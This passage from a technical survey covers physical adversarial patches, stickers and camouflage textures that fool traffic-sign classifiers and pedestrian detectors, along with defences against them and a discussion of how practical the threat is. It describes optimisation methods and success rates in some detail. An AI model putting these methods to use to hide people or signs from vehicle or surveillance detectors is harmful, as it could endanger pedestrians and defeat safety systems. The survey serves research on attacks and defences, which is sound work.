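$$\lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[J(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y^*)\big],$$

where $J$ is the classifier's loss for the target label and $T_i$ rotates or rescales the perturbation to match the sign in image $x_i$. The images included real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, because simulated transformations can miss physical effects.

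The mask $M$ limits the change to areas where stickers could go. To choose these areas, the team first computed a perturbation for the whole sign with an $L_1$ penalty, which concentrates the change in a few places. They put the mask over those places and optimised again with an $L_2$ penalty. The resulting black and white stickers were meant to look like graffiti.

The team tested the stickers on two of its own classifiers, one trained on American signs and the other mainly on German ones. The attack succeeded if the classifier classified the stop sign as a particular speed limit sign. The lab tests used 15 camera positions, and the road tests used video from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour.

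| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success in the lab (%) | Success on the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American | 100 | 100 |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100 | 84.8 |
| Stickers imitating written graffiti | American | 66.7 | n/a |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80 | 87.5 |

Restricting the change to stickers weakened the attack more than is apparent from the lab success rates. The American classifier's average confidence in the speed limit was 81% with the poster and 62% with the abstract stickers. At one position, its confidence was only 39% for the speed limit and 30% for the next most likely class.

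These were classifiers, and Eykholt and colleagues cropped each sign out of the picture by hand. With less careful random crops, the abstract stickers' success at producing the intended label fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, which could also be dangerous. A detector would have to find the sign itself, so these results don't show that a car would have driven past it.

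### Hiding a person

A stop sign always has the same shape and colours, but people differ in clothing, pose and build. Thys and colleagues dealt with this by training one patch on photographs of many pedestrians from the Inria dataset. They ran YOLOv2 to find the people, pasted the patch onto the middle of each one, and varied its size, brightness, contrast and noise, with rotations of up to 20 degrees. They then changed the patch to lower

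$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}},$$

where $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score in the image. They also tried lowering the "person" probability alone, and the product of the two scores. The table shows how many of the people YOLOv2 had originally found it still found with each patch, at a threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | People still found (%) |
|---|---|
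| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.1 |
| Trained to lower the "person" probability | 77.6 |
| Trained to lower the product | 39.3 |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.5 |

The patch trained on the class probability did only about 10 points better than random noise. Class probabilities add up to one, so lowering the probability of "person" has to raise that of at least one other class. One patch trained on the product of class probability and objectness came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector seemed to score "teddy bear" above "person". Such a patch may not work on a detector whose labels don't include a suitable class. Lowering objectness avoids this problem because the detector then has no confident box to label.

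The printed patch, about 40 centimetres wide, also worked in a video demonstration, but Thys and colleagues didn't measure how often. It had to be over the middle of the person because training had always put it there, and it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. YOLOv2 is many versions out of date, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later patches still use much of the same training procedure.

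### Patches that look natural

A loud abstract patch may hide a person from a detector, but a guard would probably still notice them. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, therefore searched the latent space of a GAN already trained to make realistic pictures. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes the steps. The attack starts with a random latent vector $z$, which the generator turns into a patch $G(z)$. It then pastes the patch onto training images, runs the detector, and uses the gradient to update $z$.

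People in several surveys found these patches much more natural than earlier ones. Hu, Kung and colleagues call the attack performance "competitive", which suggests that looking natural doesn't make the attack more successful and may make it less so. *AdvART* (2023) points out that the patch can show only objects the GAN has learned to generate, and that the search doesn't always produce a natural-looking patch, even though that is the method's main purpose. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates better and more varied images.

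*Patch of Invisibility* (2023) generates patches with a GAN and doesn't need the detector's gradients. It tests a population of latent vectors and uses the results to estimate which direction to move in. The loss combines the detection score with a smoothness term and a classification term that favours realistic patches. Either added term can make the search reject a pattern that would hide the person well.

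### Textures that cover a garment

A patch on someone's chest does nothing when they turn around. Repeating it all over the clothes makes it less effective, because the camera then usually captures pieces of several copies instead of one whole patch. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, measured this loss of effectiveness on YOLOv2. The patch by Thys and colleagues lowered average precision (AP) from 1 to 0.352. When the researchers tiled it and cut out a patch-sized piece at random, AP was 0.827, not much better for the attacker than random colours at 0.963.

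Their own method, AdvTexture, aims to make every piece of the cloth work. It has two stages:

1. Train a generator that uses only convolutions. The same filters act at every position, so a larger grid of random numbers gives a larger texture of the same kind. An extra loss term makes different random inputs give different patterns.
2. Keep the generator fixed and optimise a small grid of its inputs that repeats without a seam. At each step, take a random crop that continues from one edge to the opposite one, and improve the result.

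In one dimension, repeating the unit "abcd" gives "abcdabcd", and a crop across the join might be "cdab". Training on such crops makes the joins adversarial too. Random pieces of the finished texture lowered AP to 0.362. The single patch lowered it to 0.352, or to 0.378 when Hu, Huang and colleagues reproduced that patch from its published code. Covering a whole garment therefore barely weakened the attack in this digital test.

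Both stages helped lower the detector's average precision (AP), which was 0.470 without the second stage and 0.664 when a repeating block of pixels was optimised directly, without a generator. A single large non-repeating sheet became harder to optimise as it grew, and AP rose from 0.606 to 0.855 when its width and height were tripled. The amount of visible cloth still matters on a real person, and a dress worked much better than a skirt.

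### Camouflage on 3D bodies

AdvTexture is conspicuous, so Hu, Chu and colleagues designed AdvCaT, a texture that resembles ordinary camouflage clothing (*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, 2023). The pattern is built from a Voronoi diagram, which scatters seed points over the fabric and divides it into cells, each containing the points closest to one seed. The colour of each cell is a discrete choice, so the attack uses the Gumbel-softmax, as some text attacks do to choose words.

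AdvCaT then renders the clothes on 3D models of people and passes the gradient back to the pattern, as Athalye and colleagues did for the turtle. Because cloth is harder to simulate than hard plastic, AdvCaT also varies how the flat fabric maps onto the body and adds thin plate spline warps.

A patch restricted to camouflage patterns can be as effective as one without that restriction. On a Faster R-CNN that Li, Zhu and colleagues had trained to resist patches, AP was 56.4% under the camouflage attack AdvCaT and 60.2% under AdvTexture, where a lower AP means a stronger attack. The two attacks differ in more than appearance, so AdvCaT's 3D models may have made up for a loss caused by the restricted pattern.

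*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts the appearance further by fixing the palette in advance, for example to woodland or desert colours, and letting the attack move only the seed points. If the palette contains only printable colours, the printability penalty has little effect. The patterns still reduced person detections on several modern detectors.

*AdvTiles* (2026) learns a set of small tiles and how to arrange them. It criticises earlier camouflage for optimising the whole texture at once, which makes it depend on the pattern staying intact when the cloth folds or is partly covered. The renderer uses a more detailed human model, made of many small 3D blobs of colour, and changes the lighting to match different surroundings.

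### Keeping the pattern intact when it is resized

Distance changes how a pattern appears to the camera, even when the patch is flat and well lit. Halving the width and height of a checkerboard of single black and white pixels averages each 2 × 2 block into plain grey, but a checkerboard of 4 × 4 blocks just becomes one of 2 × 2 blocks. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* that the same pattern can fall into different frequency bands depending on how far away the person wearing it is.

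Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, respond by building the patch from larger areas of a single colour. At every training step, a standard algorithm called SLIC groups nearby pixels of similar colour. It measures the distance between a pixel and the centre of a group as

$$D = \sqrt{\omega D_s^2 + D_c^2},$$

where $D_s$ is the distance in position, $D_c$ the difference in colour, and $\omega$ the weight on position. Each pixel joins a nearby group and takes its average colour. The attack then applies random transformations, pastes the patch onto pedestrians, and lowers the highest objectness score plus a total variation penalty, much as Thys and colleagues did.

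To improve the patch, the gradient has to pass back through the grouping. Bagley and colleagues assume that a tiny change in colour doesn't move any pixel to another group, and use the implicit function theorem to derive

$$\frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial C} = A\,\Gamma A^{\top}.$$

Here $C$ and $\hat C$ are one colour channel before and after grouping, $A$ records which group each pixel belongs to, and $\Gamma$ divides by the size of each group. Every pixel receives its group's average gradient, the same result as differentiating a simple average. If three pixels in a group have gradients of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.3, each receives 0.2. The gradient does not indicate where the group borders should go, so they move only because SLIC runs again after each update.

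The table gives the AP of YOLOv2 on the Inria test images, in per cent.

| Patch | AP |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 92.2 |
| Thys and colleagues' method | 25.0 |
| The same method without the printability penalty | 44.6 |
| Grouping applied only after training | 30.6 |
| Grouping during training, 4,000 groups | 22.2 |
| Grouping during training, 3,600 groups | 16.3 |

Grouping the pixels after training weakens the attack, but the patch can adapt if they are grouped during training. Patches with fewer than 1,000 groups were ineffective. The total variation penalty made almost no difference in these digital tests, so smoothing the patch seems to weaken the attack very little.

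The size of the improvement is less certain. The last two patches differ only in the number of groups, which hardly mattered above 1,000 in the team's own tests. Yet one patch beats the older method by 9 AP points and the other by only 3. The team tried up to 216 combinations of settings, so some of the advantage may come from picking good results.

Removing the printability penalty made the patch much weaker. This is also odd, because removing a restriction should make an attack stronger, at least on a computer, where ink doesn't matter. The penalty may guide the search towards better patterns, or separate training runs may vary a lot. Either way, these numbers don't establish how much strength an attack loses when its patch has to be printable.

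Grouping helped less on detectors that the attack hadn't trained against. Over seven of them, the average AP was 60.2% with the older patch, 55.9% with 4,000 groups and 59.0% with 3,600, so the 3,600-group patch, the strongest against YOLOv2, gained almost nothing on the other detectors. When Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of cardboard figures, the new ones usually beat the old one at distances of 2 to 9 metres, though all of them tended to weaken with distance. The team also ran physical tests on other detectors but didn't report the results because the patches transferred too poorly.

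## How well patches work in physical tests

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) was an early systematic study of physical patches. The researchers trained patterns to lower the objectness scores of several detectors, printed the patterns on posters and clothes, and measured how well each one worked on other detectors and datasets.

A printed patch is usually less effective than the image file it came from. According to *AdvScene* (2026), it must still work after being printed and captured by a camera, despite sensor noise and changes in viewpoint, distance and light. Cameras also sharpen and compress a picture before the detector receives it. Training a patch over random views accounts for only some of these effects.

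Distance is the best-documented problem. At 9 metres, a patch covers a ninth of the image area it covers at 3 metres. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports success rates of up to 100% at 2 metres and 99% at 3 metres for printed clothes. It reports that the patterns did not affect detectors at longer range because the patches, at 29 by 43 centimetres, were too small.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, printed 30 kinds of patch and took 540 frames of them with a phone at different distances, angles and light levels. The patches lost much of their effect with distance, as average precision (AP) rose from 60% to 85% by 9 metres. (The paper gives the starting distance as 0 metres, but the shortest distance it lists is 3 metres.) Brighter light also weakened the patches. They were most effective when the person was turned no more than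 about 30 degrees away from the camera.

### Choosing a measure

A patch can lower AP sharply even when the detector still finds every person. It may break one box around a pedestrian into several smaller ones, none of which overlaps the true box enough to count as correct. AP then treats the pedestrian as missed, but a car would still brake. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attack as successful only if no box touches the person at all. The table compares the two measures in digital tests, averaged over eight detectors. All the patches except the random one were trained against YOLOv2.

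| Patch | mAP (%) | Images with a completely missed person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 83.4 | 19.9 |
| Thys and colleagues | 78.2 | 25.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | 75.4 | 28.5 |
| T-SEA, designed to transfer | 46.4 | 39.3 |
| P³A, by Cao and colleagues | 32.5 | 48.9 |

On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA lowered mAP to 53%, compared with 83% for the random pattern, but the share of images with a missed person rose only from 23% to 26%. This stricter measure also has a weakness, because it counts an image as a success if any one person in it disappears, which is why even a random pattern scores 20%.

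For video, the share of frames missed is easy to understand but doesn't show whether the misses are consecutive. Suppose two patches each hide a person in 50 of 100 frames, at 30 frames per second. One works on every other frame, so the detector misses the person for only a thirtieth of a second at a time, a gap that a tracker can easily bridge. The other works on 50 frames in a row, so the detector misses the person for 1.7 seconds. The longest unbroken miss is therefore the most useful of these measures for a car, provided the study also reports the speed and distance.

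### A pedestrian in front of a moving car

Cao and colleagues attached a patch printed on A4 paper to the chest of a pedestrian who stood still facing a car, and filmed from inside the car as it approached at about 7 km/h from 20 metres away. With blank paper, the detector YOLOv4-tiny found the pedestrian reliably. With the P³A patch, it missed the pedestrian for 2.30 seconds without a break, over roughly the last four metres. The longest misses with three older patches lasted 0.40, 0.30 and 0.17 seconds.

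This is a large improvement over the older patches, but it's weaker evidence that a patch could cause an accident. The approach took about ten seconds and the longest miss lasted 2.30 seconds, so the detector must have found the pedestrian at least a few times. A driving system could have acted on those detections. At 30 km/h, the last four metres take about half a second, and by then braking would be too late anyway. The test also used a small, old detector running on phone footage, with no tracker or brakes attached.

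*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well patches transfer among eight detectors. Its patch, TriPatch, attacks the confidence scores, the box positions and non-maximum suppression together. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which detectors are the victims and which the surrogates, but the text's version fits the numbers better. If the text is right, transfer depended heavily on the victim, since every patch reduced YOLOv2's mAP on the Inria photographs to about 1% or less, but none reduced Faster R-CNN's below 28%.

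The results above come from digital tests. In the physical test, volunteers wore a 24-centimetre patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, at angles of up to 30 degrees, with 20 trials per setting. Yan and colleagues report high success rates and call 1.5 metres "far-range". That distance might be realistic for a camera at a door, but most surveillance cameras are further away, and a car 1.5 metres from a pedestrian has almost no time to stop.

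### Infrared patches

Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces emit, so coloured ink has little effect on what they record. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a coarse grid from insulating tape and aluminium foil, which emits little heat and looks cold to the camera. They also built a switchable version from 24 small panels whose heat emission changes with the applied voltage. The table gives success rates in per cent.

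| Patch | Indoors | In a field | In a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil, general pattern | 94.5 | 82.4 | 52.8 |
| Foil, pattern for fields | 93.3 | 91.2 | 31.0 |
| Foil, pattern for cities | 93.7 | 68.6 | 80.4 |
| Switchable, pattern for fields | n/a | 82.4 | 41.7 |
| Switchable, pattern for cities | n/a | 68.6 | 56.3 |

Indoors, distance mattered much less than for the printed patches above. Success fell only from 98.2% at 2 metres to 90.1% at 8 metres, perhaps because large blocks stay visible when they appear smaller. The background mattered more than distance. A pattern made for fields worked on 91% of field images but only 31% of city images.

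Switching patterns is meant to solve this problem. The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to 91.55% for the switchable patch, but its best result in the table is 82.35%. In the city, it did only slightly better than the general foil patch and far worse than the foil patch made for cities. Its 6 × 4 grid is coarser than the 8 × 6 grid used for the foil, which may partly explain the gap. Success also depended on the detector in digital tests, where the attack succeeded on 81% of targets against YOLOv5 but only 24% against the newer YOLOv8.

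### Commercial traffic-sign recognition

Most physical tests use detectors that anyone can download, but Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They reproduced three attacks that hide signs from detectors, including the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each attack on two surrogate detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine.

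The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the other 28. Both successful combinations involved the same car's stop-sign recognition, and one used the Eykholt stickers. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, though the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

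The team then found that some of the cars keep signs in memory after they disappear from view. They showed a car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right moment. Ordinary object tracking typically holds a detection for at most three seconds.

A car with such a memory needs to see a sign only once. To hide the sign, an attack has to succeed during the whole approach, but to invent one, it has to succeed only briefly. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the attack fools the detector on a share $f_j$ of the frames in stretch $j$, they estimate the chances of success as

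$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{invent}} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

If a patch has a 50% chance of success in each of five independent stretches of frames, it would hide an object in all five 3% of the time and make the detector report a nonexistent object in at least one 97% of the time. The usual measure, the average success rate over all frames, would be 50% for both attacks.

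The team applied these formulas to outdoor measurements of printed stop-sign attacks on open detectors. Even when the attacker knew the detector, the estimated success rate of the Eykholt stickers was 56.8% when counted by frame but only 6.6% when counted by approach. For the other two attacks, SIB and FTE, the rate dropped from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%, respectively. On detectors the attacker didn't know, SIB's estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making the detector report a sign that wasn't there.

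Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next, which is doubtful for the same sticker on the same drive. But the Eykholt stickers fooled the detector on only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, and an attack that has to work at every distance can't succeed much more often than it does at its worst distance.

Memory doesn't explain the results from the cars themselves, however, because the car that was fooled had it and the only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition. Differences between the cars' detectors probably mattered more. The low test speed also helped the cars, since a car has about 22 seconds to see a sign from 50 metres away at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph.

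### Removing the patch

Many defences try to find and erase the patch before the detector processes the image. LGS smooths areas where the pixel values change abruptly. SAC and PAD outline the suspected patch, NAPGuard uses a second detector trained to find patches, and NutNet uses a generative model to look for regions that differ from ordinary images.

Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences on 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the average AP for people was 31%. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each raised it to about 76%. NutNet had the highest worst-case AP, at 56%, and took 71 milliseconds per image, while PAD took about 30 seconds. Defences that located patches more accurately didn't always protect the detector better. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet.

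These results came from images of 416 × 416 pixels. Cao and colleagues tried PAD and NAPGuard on larger images from driving datasets, where people and patches take up less of the picture. NAPGuard's AP for detecting patches fell from 99% on Inria to between 43% and 58% on these images. On KITTI driving scenes, PAD increased the share of images with a completely missed person from 38% to 51%. It often missed the patch and blacked out something else. In the photographs by Zheng and colleagues, PAD sometimes wrongly identified the person as a patch.

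Natural-looking patches are harder to spot, but the ones in the benchmark also reduced average precision (AP) less. Without a defence, AP was 73% under the GAN-generated patches by Hu, Kung and colleagues, compared with 37% under T-SEA. The six defences reported for the GAN-generated patches changed AP by between −6 and +10 points. Retraining three defences on a wider range of patches made them work better, including against two kinds of patch that weren't in the training data.

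An attacker who knows about the defence can train a patch to fool both the defence and the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks easily defeated SAC but hardly affected PAD. They attribute PAD's resistance to its segmentation model, which is so complex that its gradients are hard to use. This could be gradient masking, as with defences for classifiers, and a better search might still succeed.

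Certified defences avoid this uncertainty because they come with a proof. In a test with one T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, the two certified methods reached an AP of 68.5% and 69.2%, while PAD and NutNet reached about 87%. The test didn't include adaptive attacks, against which a proof is most valuable. The proofs require a limit on the number and size of patches, and one method's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

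### Training and filtering against adaptive attacks

Adversarial training changes the detector instead of cleaning the image. In PBCAT, Li and colleagues give each object in a training image a 50% chance of carrying a patch at a random position. They divide the patch into 64 squares, keep the half with the largest gradients, and change every pixel of the image by up to 4/255. Training on square patches alone gave an AP of 35.4% under the Thys patch, compared with 37.3% without any defence. Adding the whole-image changes raised AP to 72.8%, and also choosing the squares by gradient raised it to 77.6%.

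Zhang and colleagues combine adversarial training with a filter called ASD, which looks for unusually strong contrast at several scales. For a 2 × 2 block of grey values with $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, one of its measurements is

$$\frac{|a-b+c-d|}{2}.$$

One-pixel black and white stripes give a value of 1, while stripes with pixel values of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.1. The filter combines this measurement with similar ones in the other directions, averages over neighbouring blocks, and blurs areas where the result exceeds 0.17. It repeats the process on smaller versions of the image, with adjusted thresholds, to catch coarser patterns too.

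Zhang and colleagues designed three attacks against their own filter. The first used gradients computed through the filter, the second added a penalty for triggering it, and the third used only colour values between 0.415 and 0.585, a range too narrow to trigger it. The third attack was the most effective against the filter alone, lowering AP to 58.8%. It failed against the filter combined with adversarial training. AP stayed at 92.7% because a low-contrast pattern resembles the small changes that adversarial training covers. The penalty attack was the strongest against the combined defence, leaving AP at 88.0%.

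The next table gives Faster R-CNN's AP (in per cent) under digital attacks adapted to each defence. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the person's clothes. The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from Li and colleagues. The two teams got nearly the same figures for ordinary adversarial training, so the rows should be roughly comparable.

| Defence | Thys patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
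|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Jedi, another patch remover | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training on small pixel changes | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| ASD filter with adversarial training | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

Patch removal gave almost no protection against adversarial clothing, perhaps because the clothing has no small patch to cut out. PBCAT kept more than half the AP and lowered AP on unaltered Inria images only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.4%. It was less reliable on other detectors. AP under AdvTexture was only 16.8% with DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector.

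Both teams argue that digital tests are harder for a defence because printing weakens a pattern. This is reasonable for a given pattern and detector, but it doesn't cover the small, distant patches that defeated PAD and NAPGuard. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-wrote both defence papers and both papers on clothing attacks, so attacks by an independent team would be a useful check.

### Practical threat or laboratory effect?

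Researchers who call patches a practical threat mostly rely on tests of open detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches kept high success rates after printing and in real scenes, and concludes that they would work in practical deployments. The tests by Cao, Yan and Chen and their colleagues support the narrower claim that someone who knows or can approximate the detector can often hide a person from it, usually when that person is close to the camera and facing it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that its signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, but it tested only one system.

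Sceptics question whether a detector's mistakes change how the car drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three published attacks on four detectors, together with the tracking, planning and control that follow, and found limitations that kept the attacks from reliably affecting the car's behaviour. The paper also presents a new attack, designed around the whole system and aimed at overcoming these limitations. The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from the car tests by Wang and colleagues, which show that existing attacks rarely transfer to commercial cars, although an attack can work every time on a vulnerable car.

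For driving, the sceptics have the better evidence on attacks that hide signs. Their case is much weaker for attacks that make a car detect signs that aren't there. A car's memory makes these attacks easier, and Wang and colleagues didn't try them in their tests on the four cars. The sceptics' case also doesn't carry over directly to surveillance, because a camera that records someone without raising an alarm has already failed, and none of these studies tested a commercial surveillance system.
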